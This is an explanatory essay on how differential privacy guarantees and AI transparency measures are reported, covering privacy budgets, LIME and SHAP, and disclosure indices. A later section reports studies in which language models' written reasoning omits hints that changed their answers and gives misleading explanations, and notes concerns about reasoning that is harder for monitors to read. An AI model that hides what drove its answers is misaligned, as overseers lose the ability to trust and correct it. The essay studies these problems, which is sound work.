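Developers can pretrain a model on "public" data without any protection, fine-tune it on private data, and report a privacy budget for the fine-tuning alone. They have a strong incentive to do so because protecting all of the training can greatly reduce accuracy. Cyffers reports that a model trained entirely with differential privacy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reaches 39.2% accuracy with an epsilon of 8, while the best ordinary models reach about 90%. But the public data may overlap with the private data, in which case the budget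 should cover both. Public data can also be sensitive. Someone who gives their contact details in a patent may not expect a language model to repeat them in an advertisement. The approach also favours models too large to run on people's own devices, so users have to send their data to a company and trust it.

Another way is to report a central budget instead of a local one. Suppose 10,000 people train a model together, and each person's phone adds noise to its messages before sending them to a server. The local budget describes what the server could learn from one person's messages, and the central budget describes what an outsider could learn from the combined result. When the server adds the messages together, the noise grows with the square root of the number of people, while each person's influence stays the same. A local budget of 10 therefore becomes a central budget of about 10 / √10,000,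 or 0.1. The permitted factor falls from about 22,000 to 1.1, although the system has not changed.

Both figures are correct, but the smaller one applies only if the server is trustworthy. A trusted server can sometimes offer real improvements, for example by removing outliers. Cyffers objects to comparisons that treat the central system as more private when only the accounting differs.

Researchers can also protect only the label, such as whether someone clicked on an advertisement, and treat everything else about the person as public. Cyffers objects that if a model predicts the label accurately from the other data, those data are sensitive too. This problem is only partly due to protecting the label alone, because full differential privacy also allows people to infer one person's traits from patterns in other people's data. With label-only protection, however, a model may also memorise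 and reveal the unprotected data, such as a person's age or medical history, and the reported privacy budget would not account for this.

Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* that many systems satisfy the definition of differential privacy for a range of epsilon and delta pairs. A company can also report a smaller epsilon by choosing a larger delta, and readers who look only at epsilon may think the system has become more private.

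Cyffers's position paper does not measure how often researchers do any of this, but her examples show that the reported budget can fall a hundredfold without any change to the system. She also warns that reviewers who expect the smallest epsilon may reject a good new method because nobody has yet found the best proof for it.

### Apple's first deployment

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to learn things like which emoji and new words people typed. Each device would add noise to its data before sending it, to protect users even from Apple. The company did not publish its privacy budget. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out by examining the software's code, changing its settings and watching what it sent (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

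They found that each item had an epsilon of 1 or 2, which is in line with the academic literature. But the software also gave each type of data a daily allowance of items:

| Type of data | Epsilon per item | Items allowed per day | Epsilon per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

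The Mac software did not yet collect links into apps, so its actual maximum was 6 a day. On the iPhone, which allowed only one new word a day, the maximum was 14 a day. The allowance was renewed every day and any unused part carried over, so the total had no upper limit. An iPhone user could reach 420 in a month.

Cyffers writes that Apple had advertised a privacy budget of 1, but Tang and colleagues found that Apple had given no figure. They argue that users could not make an informed choice about opting in, and that Apple could weaken the protection without anyone noticing. The permitted daily privacy loss had already risen by at least 29 in a test version of the next iPhone software.

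Apple disputed many of the findings, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*. The same article reports that Google claimed an epsilon of 2 in most cases for a similar system in Chrome, with a lifetime maximum of 8 or 9. Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, said of Apple's figures that "anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee", according to 9to5Mac.

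Even with a total of 420, Apple may not have been able to identify everyone's emoji. The reports carried no user or device identifiers, and if Apple could not link one person's reports from different days, the risk was much lower than the sum suggests. Tang and colleagues left the question of whether Apple could link them to future work. But relying on this protection would require users to trust Apple not to link the reports, and the noise was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

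### Whether the difficulty lies in epsilon or in privacy

Despite the criticism of how people use the budget, Cyffers wants to keep it. She mainly argues that ε is hard to choose because privacy risk is hard to estimate, and that any other rigorous method would face the same difficulty. She thinks the complaint that "no one knows how to set ε" does harm, because organisations can use it as an excuse to adopt methods that look simpler but protect less.

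Cyffers would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to protect data by means other than differential privacy. She says critics of differential privacy often assume that such alternatives work until someone breaks them, and past failures support her. Netflix once published film ratings without names, and researchers matched some of them to public profiles on the film website IMDb, revealing those people's complete Netflix viewing histories. InstaHide, a method of disguising training images, was still promoted as private after researchers had shown that they could fully reconstruct the images.

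She also compares epsilon to accuracy, which nobody considers a useless metric even though most people can't say how accurate a medical test needs to be. A high privacy budget can also be informative. If it remains high after careful accounting, either researchers need better algorithms or the task consists of learning the information that should stay private, as in targeted advertising.

This is a good argument against abandoning differential privacy, but it gives limited help to someone who has to choose a value for epsilon. Cyffers says the order of magnitude matters more than the exact value. Benthall and Cummings report that early theoretical work suggested values like 0.1 or 0.01, while practitioners now tend to use 1 to 8. They consider the lack of practical guidance one of the largest barriers to adoption.

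Cyffers is less convincing about how to report a guarantee. She recommends converting every guarantee to a single pair of epsilon and delta so that people can compare them, and doesn't consider a slightly loose conversion a serious problem. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, show that the conversion can be very loose. They consider an attacker who tries to tell whose data a model was trained on, and who wrongly identifies 10% of the people whose data wasn't used. For one realistic image classifier, a full analysis proves that this attacker can correctly identify at most 61% of the people whose data was used. Someone who knew only the reported epsilon and delta would calculate a limit of 99.95%. Comparing the pairs can also mislead, since a system with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of one in a billion can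 be more private in every respect than one with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of one in 100,000.

Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting a single number, μ (mu), from a variant called Gaussian differential privacy. It means that telling whether a person is in the data is at least as hard as telling whether one random draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. With μ = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of the people not in the data can correctly flag at most 39% of those who are. This number describes the privacy of the most common private training method almost exactly, but it fits some other methods less well.

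Terada and colleagues prefer to keep the familiar epsilon scale. For a chosen rate of false accusations, they report the epsilon that would limit the attacker equally if delta were zero. By this measure, the epsilon of 19.61 reported for 2020 US census data is equivalent to about 3 to 4. Even that is not especially strong, since the equivalent of 4.25 at a false accusation rate of 1% still lets an attacker identify up to 70% of people.

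These proposals are compatible. A company can publish epsilon and delta for comparison and add the limit on an attacker's success at one or two stated rates of false accusation, which most readers will find easier to understand.

### Language models trained with differential privacy

Most private training uses an algorithm called DP-SGD, which keeps any single training example from having much influence on the model. At each step, it calculates how every example would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise.

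Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters. When it came out in 2025, it was the largest openly released model trained privately from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They compare it with two ordinary models, Gemma 3 at the same size and GPT-2 from 2019. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had the same three models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The first three rows of the table come from Google and the last two from Ramesh and colleagues.

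| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google's researchers conclude that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training. The most worrying result is that VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2 on the science articles. The subjects of those articles had no Wikipedia page until after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably seen the pages in training and GPT-2 could not have.

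In return, VaultGemma seems to memorise very little. The researchers took about a million samples of its training data, gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near matches, while every ordinary Gemma model produced some. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, though the test would not detect a fact that the model reveals in other words.

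Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles it had not seen. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 32.9%, so it learned nothing measurable about these topics with an epsilon of 8. On science topics, accuracy fell less, from 56.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to about 53.5% with either epsilon. Human checkers who compared the ordinary model with the one at an epsilon of 16 found the same tendency.

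This is probably because the noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, is the usual way to measure how much privacy training degrades a model, but it can miss this problem. On science topics, the privately trained models often had better perplexity even though they made more false claims.

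The researchers then taught the small model GPT-2 some invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it did not learn any of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 rounds of training. That threshold probably doesn't apply to large training sets, where the noise matters less. VaultGemma learned some general knowledge with an epsilon of only 2. But differential privacy is most likely to suppress rare facts, because the algorithm treats a fact that appears in only one person's data the same way as a secret.

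The budgets for these models apply to sequences of tokens, not to people or whole documents. VaultGemma's sequences are 1,024 tokens long, and the fine-tuned GPT-J's are 512. A long document fills several sequences, and VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. If one person's text fills seven sequences, the basic guarantee for that person weakens from an epsilon of 2 to 14, and the permitted factor rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. Google states the unit clearly, but a headline with only "epsilon of 2" would mislead readers.

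### Privacy labels and public registries

NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor that promises its software makes re-identification impossible. Differential privacy never does this, but a buyer may not know that. The agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), set out the factors to consider and some common pitfalls.

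Some researchers want a standard label, like the nutrition labels on food. In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 experts about what it should include. All of them wanted the privacy parameters, such as epsilon and delta. They also mentioned the unit of protection, the accuracy of the results, the method and its settings, who handles the raw data, the results of test attacks, and an explanation of what the guarantee means.

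Seven of the experts said that people often overlook the unit of protection. One observed that companies claim to protect each user when they only protect each device, so someone with a phone and a laptop gets less protection than the claim suggests. The experts disagreed about other items. Some feared that companies would use accuracy figures to talk people into accepting weaker privacy, or that reassuring results from test attacks would hide the worst case. The study is a reasonable guide to what specialists need, but it did not test whether a label helps non-specialists.

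A public registry would let people compare systems. Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues proposed one in 2019, and the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry launched in 2025 (OpenDP, *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*). *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) develops a standard format for its entries. Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) propose that NIST host the registry, with an editorial process to check that entries are reliable. They hope it will help companies agree on good practice, let regulators judge new systems against existing ones, and encourage companies to publish their choices.

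A registry could also make Cyffers's problem worse if readers rank the entries by epsilon. Privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines partly addresses this in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. His main list includes only systems whose makers have published both the privacy parameters and the privacy unit, so a small epsilon alone isn't enough to qualify. He puts the other systems at the end.

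### What an honest report must state

The items below would let a reader detect most of the problems described above.

| What to state | What a reader could otherwise miss |
|---|---|
| Epsilon and delta, and the limit on an attacker at a stated rate of false accusations | A small epsilon that comes from a large delta, or a limit that is much looser than the real one |
| The unit: a person, device, day, document or sequence | One person's data may fill many units |
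| The total over time, and whether the budget renews | A small budget per item can add up without limit |
| Which data the budget covers | Unprotected pretraining data, or protection for labels only |
| Who sees the data before the noise is added, with separate budgets for the server and for outsiders | A central budget that assumes a trustworthy server |
| The loss of accuracy, including on rare facts and with measures other than perplexity | A model that is private but often wrong |
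| The results of test attacks, with a description of each attack | A stronger attack might still succeed |
| Why the data are collected, who receives the results and what they may do with them | A well-protected calculation that nobody should be making |

Suppose the 10,000 people in the earlier example are training a model for a phone keyboard. The company could truthfully advertise an epsilon of 0.1. An honest report would add that this figure applies only to outsiders who see the finished model, and that epsilon is 10 against the company's own server. The second figure is the relevant one for a customer who does not trust the company. The report would also say whether these guarantees cover everything a person typed or only one message, whether the company plans to train the model again next month, and what unprotected text it used for pretraining.

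## Choosing measures of transparency

A privacy report needs separate figures for the company's own server and for outsiders, and transparency depends even more on the audience. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether the bank has its facts right and what would change the decision. An engineer wants to find the fault behind a bad output. A regulator wants to know how the company built the system and how the system treats thousands of people. Source code could help the engineer but would be useless to most applicants, so choosing a measure should start with who needs the information and what they have to do with it.

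Even one person may need several kinds of information. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an employer whose software predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. The employer takes a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. An explanation of the model can tell the applicant which facts produced the forecast, but it can't justify treating the forecast as a judgement of character or rejecting people because of it. Mukundan and colleagues argue that applicants need a real chance to challenge such a judgement, without having to prove an inner quality that nobody can observe.

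The model's accuracy doesn't establish why people leave either, because different causes can produce the same data, as with the bank's records of late payments. The employer would need other evidence, such as interviews with those who left.

### How LIME and SHAP work

Many models are too complicated to read, so developers often add post-hoc explanations, which use a separate method to explain a decision after the model makes it. Two of the best-known methods are LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017).

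LIME explains one decision at a time:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the case.
2. Run the real model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the real model's outputs. The weights are the explanation.

LIME's fidelity, or how closely the simple model matches the real one, concerns only cases near the original.

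SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features. It starts from a baseline, such as an average applicant, and replaces the baseline's features with the real applicant's one by one. The credit for feature i is the average, over every possible order, of

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

where S is the set of features already replaced and v is the model's output at that point. The credits always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's.

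Both methods assume that each feature contributes separately and that the contributions add up, which can mislead when features interact. Suppose a lender's model is f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is 1 for a steady income, x₂ is 1 for a clean payment record, and the lender approves an applicant when f is 1. The slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁.

An applicant at (1, 0) has a steady income but has missed payments. Near that point the slopes are 0 and 1, so a local linear explanation is f ≈ x₂, which gives income no weight. For an applicant at (0, 1), the explanation is f ≈ x₁, which gives the payment record no weight. Both explanations have nearly perfect fidelity close to the applicant, and both correctly identify what that person should change. But the first applicant might conclude that income doesn't matter, repair the payment record, take a break from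 work and be refused again.

The result also depends on how wide an area the explanation covers. If it counts all four combinations of 0 and 1 equally, the best linear fit gives each feature a weight of 0.5. The baseline is the equivalent choice in SHAP. The table gives the credits for the applicant at (1, 0), assuming the four combinations are equally common.

| Baseline | Credit for income | Credit for payment record |
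|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither | 0 | 0 |
| An applicant with both | 0 | −1 |
| The average applicant | +0.125 | −0.375 |

Every row is a correct calculation for the same person and model. The second row is probably the most useful to the applicant, because it compares them with someone who got the loan. A company that wanted to play down the role of payment records could publish the first row. A report of SHAP values should therefore state the baseline, much as a privacy report should state the unit of protection.

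### What a fidelity score can miss

Some explanations try to summarise the whole model, for instance as a short list of rules. Suppose a list agrees with the model on 9,600 of 10,000 cases, a fidelity of 96%. The other 400 cases could be scattered at random, or they could be everyone in one small group to whom the model applies a different rule. In the second case, fidelity is 100% for everyone else and 0% for the group, and the people with the most reason to complain get a false explanation. An auditor who checks 50 random cases has about a 13% chance of seeing nobody from the group.

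Optimising fidelity can make this worse. If the list has room for only five rules, a rule about the small group might have to replace one that gets 500 other cases right. Fidelity would fall from 96% to 95%, so a developer who maximises the score would leave the group out. Reporting fidelity separately for each group would reveal the problem, if the auditor thinks to check that group.

A developer can also manipulate explanations deliberately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a classifier could discriminate by race while these two explanation methods attributed its decisions to irrelevant features. An auditor should therefore test the system's behaviour directly rather than rely only on the company's explanations.

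### Whether explanations depend on the model

An explanation can look sensible without describing the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. In one test, they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the highlighting changed. In another, they trained classifiers on randomly shuffled labels. A good explanation should change in both tests, because the model has either lost what it learned or never learned the real task.

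Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced much the same pictures after researchers randomised the model's weights. They mostly picked out edges in the photograph, which viewers can easily mistake for the object the model recognised. Simple gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did respond to the changes. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of images and tasks may explain some of these results, so failing the test does not prove that a method ignores the model. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is accurate, since it can depend on the model and still describe it wrongly.

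### Whether explanations help people

Ribeiro and colleagues reported an encouraging small study with LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow. They showed some of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Snow is easy to see in a picture, so the result may not carry over to subtler faults.

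Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output on new cases. On tabular data, LIME explanations raised people's accuracy by about 11 percentage points, but on text they made no clear difference.

Being able to predict a model's output doesn't necessarily help people make better decisions with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see how a two-feature model reached its price were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

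In another set of experiments, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations didn't help further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Trust is a poor measure of transparency. Suppose, for example, that a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80.

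| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Total advice accepted | 76 | 92 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 80 |

A survey would probably find that the explanations had increased trust. But people make as many mistakes as before, and they now catch 4 of the system's errors instead of 12.

### Models that people can read

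The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions shouldn't rely on post-hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it usually can't tell which ones.

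Rudin also finds that when data come in tables with meaningful features, careful work often produces a readable model that predicts about as well as an opaque one, despite the common assumption that it would be less accurate. One of her examples is an alternative to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. This alternative predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rule is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, and a defendant can check it against their own record in seconds.

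Her evidence is strongest for this kind of data. Nobody has built a fully readable model that matches a large language model at writing or coding. The apartment experiments are also a problem for her view, because the visible workings made it harder to notice mistakes. A readable rule can still predict the wrong thing, as the rule for defendants does by predicting arrests rather than crimes. Mukundan and colleagues note that even a fully transparent calculation doesn't establish what its output means.

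None of these replies justifies using an unreadable model when a readable one works as well. Rudin proposes that organisations should not use a black box for an important decision if an equally accurate readable model exists, or should at least report how well readable models perform. That requirement is sensible for lending or bail, and it would give regulators something easier to check than a fidelity score.

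### Scores for disclosure

Regulators and business customers often want to know about the company as well as individual decisions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes it as a composite index, which measures a complex concept by adding up many simple indicators.

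The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power that went into a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator and initially agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

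| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has got worse since 2024, but the averages are weak evidence for this because only 9 of the indicators stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the set of companies changed too. Individual cases are more convincing. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

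The stricter indicators were partly a response to empty disclosures. Earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". Companies must now list the capabilities they specifically trained the model to have. Another change is more lenient. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can now get the point by admitting this and naming the cloud provider that does know. That is fair to the company, but the reader still doesn't learn the figure.

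A total score can also hide differences in what companies disclose. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, but Google met 10 indicators that Amazon did not, and Amazon met 8 that Google did not. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the choice of components and weights defines what a composite index measures, so someone has to defend that choice on its merits. A regulator who cares about training data should look directly at the indicators that cover it. The average company met only 15% of the indicators on the properties of training data, such as its size and mix of languages.

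Companies can also disclose information without making it understood. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only two published the code and prompts that others would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out its answers or had memorised them. The index measures whether information is public, not whether a customer, journalist or regulator can use it to reach a correct conclusion. For instance, one indicator covers whether users can see the text a model produces on the way to an answer, but not whether that text reliably describes how the model got there.

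### A language model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an explanation, but it may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the study used six types of hint, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

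Young ran a similar test on 12 openly available models. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

The scoring method also matters a great deal. Young scored the same responses in two ways. In the first, an AI judge decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, a keyword search accepted any response that mentioned the hint, and three AI judges voted on the rest.

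| Hint | Acknowledged, by single judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

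The professor's opinion has the second-lowest acknowledgement rate by one scoring method and the highest by the other. Models often mention the professor but then present the answer as their own conclusion, and a keyword search counts the mention as an acknowledgement. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without the scoring rule.

Transparency also depends on which text people can see. By a rougher keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A user who saw only that model's final answers would get no sign that the hints had influenced them.

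Some researchers dispute what these hint tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for certain words can mislead because a model may repeat a hint that didn't influence it. An explanation can be accurate but incomplete, though leaving out a hint that changed the answer matters to anyone who relies on the explanation. Newer models are also influenced by hints less often, which gives researchers fewer cases to study.

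Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid hints and test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The observer, which is another AI model, sees a question and the model's answer, then guesses its answer to a similar question. For example, the model might assess two patients for heart disease who differ only in age. The observer guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

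(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the score is 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained useful information.

However, most of that information may not be specific to the model. When the researchers replaced the model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Any plausible explanation of an answer seems to help considerably, and the model's own explanation adds a little more.

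About 6% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation was that it wouldn't take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An average score can be high despite failures like this, and Mayne and colleagues warn that theirs may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

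Larger models are not reliably more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and finds that the success rate rises by about 12 percentage points each time model size doubles. But Young found almost no relationship with size, and Mayne and colleagues found one in only some model families. The three tests measure different abilities, so a good result on one does not replace the other two.

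In its *Safety overview* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most safety tests, but that its reasoning was harder to monitor. A model can therefore become less transparent without behaving worse. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised similar concerns about their own recent models. They also warn that training a model to make its reasoning look acceptable can make that reasoning less informative.

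Davies and Bearman find that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some but measure different things, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety reports. Davies and Bearman want companies to publish several measures and to let qualified outsiders see the models' reasoning so they can check the results. One of the most useful measures compares how many harmful actions a monitor catches when it can read the model's reasoning with how many it catches from the model's actions alone. This shows how much the reasoning helps oversight, even if it isn't a perfect record of how the model works. OpenAI was publicly criticized after disclosing a bad score but released the model anyway, so publishing a score may not be enough to improve it.

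### Tests for each purpose

The tests below measure whether people can do something with the information.

| Purpose | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | Put a factual error in some test records and ask people to find it and get the decision corrected | People accept the wrong decision or can't get it changed |
| Learning what to change | Make the change that the explanation suggests and run the system again | The decision stays the same |
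| Fixing a fault | Build a known fault into the model and ask engineers to find it | They find it no more often than without the explanation |
| Using a system's advice | Count how often people accept right and wrong advice | Acceptance of wrong advice rises as much as acceptance of right advice |
| Regulating a system | Ask inspectors to predict its decisions on new cases, including cases from small groups | Predictions are good overall but poor for one group |
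| Monitoring a language model | Compare the problems a monitor catches with and without the model's reasoning | The reasoning adds nothing |

A notice can meet a hiring law's disclosure requirement and still fail the first of these tests. Adding detail doesn't always help, because it can overwhelm readers. Explanations can also reveal private information about the people in the training data.

Each test needs a comparison group that gets no explanation. A group that gets a plausible explanation from another source is also worth adding, because such explanations did well in the study by Mayne and colleagues. Suppose a bank tests whether applicants can find an error in their records, and 20% find it with no explanation, 35% with a generic list of common reasons for refusal and 38% with the bank's personalised explanation. The bank could truthfully report that its explanations nearly double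 the success rate. But the generic list achieves 15 points of that 18-point gain, and most applicants still miss the error. A copy of the record, with a way to correct it, might help them more.

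## Meeting fairness, privacy and transparency requirements together

A bank that explains its decisions to applicants must also protect other customers' records and treat groups of applicants fairly. Each requirement can make another harder to meet. Some of these conflicts are mathematically unavoidable. Others come from a small dataset, a poor method or a law, and shrink or disappear when that changes. Knowing the source of a conflict helps, because a company can blame privacy or fairness requirements for a loss it could have avoided.

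### Noise and small groups

A common way to publish a count with differential privacy is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a standard deviation of √2 / ε. When ε is 0.1, that is about 14 people, whatever the size of the group. Fourteen people are 28% of a group of 50 but 0.03% of a group of 50,000.

This much noise can make a fairness audit useless. Suppose an employer recommends half of a large group of applicants and 20 of the 50 applicants in a small one, which gives an impact ratio of 0.8. If the employer adds the noise to the count of 20, an error of one standard deviation changes the count to 6 or 34, and the ratio to 0.24 or 1.36.

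The noise averages zero, but replacing negative counts with zero can introduce a bias. Suppose a village has 45 Native American residents and 5 others. A statistical agency publishes the exact total of 50, adds the same noise to the count of other residents, replaces any negative result with zero, and records the rest of the 50 as Native American. On average, it will publish 8 other residents and 42 Native Americans.

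### The 2020 US census

Federal law requires the US Census Bureau to ensure that its statistics never reveal information about a specific person, even indirectly, according to the bureau's *Differential Privacy and the 2020 Census* (2021). For the 2010 census, the bureau relied partly on swapping, which exchanges some records between areas. It later tested this protection by trying to reconstruct individual records from its own published tables. According to slides from the Arizona Commerce Authority, the bureau got the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity exactly right for 46% of the population. By linking the reconstructed records to commercial databases, it re-identified 52 million people, or 17%. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged the bureau's analysis valid in *Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census*.

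The US Census Bureau decided in 2017 that its older methods of protecting confidentiality would not be enough, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). It replaced them with the TopDown algorithm. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the algorithm adds noise to important counts, keeps a few statistics exact as a matter of policy, and then adjusts the results to produce a consistent set of records.

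The bureau ran versions of the algorithm on 2010 data and released the results so that people could see the effects. The National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020) records a workshop on the first release, published in October 2019. Norman DeWeaver, a consultant, compared that release with the published 2010 counts of people who identified only as American Indian or Alaska Native. The median difference was 4% on reservations with at least 500 such residents and 52% on those with fewer, where many counts fell. Federal housing money for tribes depends partly on these counts. The median difference in total population for whole counties was only 0.2%.

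William Sexton of the Census Bureau told the National Academies workshop that the final adjustment caused much more error than the noise did. It also caused the bias, which tended to raise small counts and lower large ones. Matthew Berman of the University of Alaska Anchorage suggested that this hurt Native villages because the algorithm kept the Native count from exceeding the total, so in a mostly Native village the count had more room to go down than up. The invented village above loses Native residents for the same reason. Differential privacy does not require this bias, so the bureau could work on reducing it without weakening the privacy guarantee.

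By April 2021 the bureau had changed the algorithm and its geographic hierarchy. It published two more test releases that differed only in their privacy budgets. The National Congress of American Indians' *2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System* (2021) compares both releases with the 2010 counts for 617 tribal lands.

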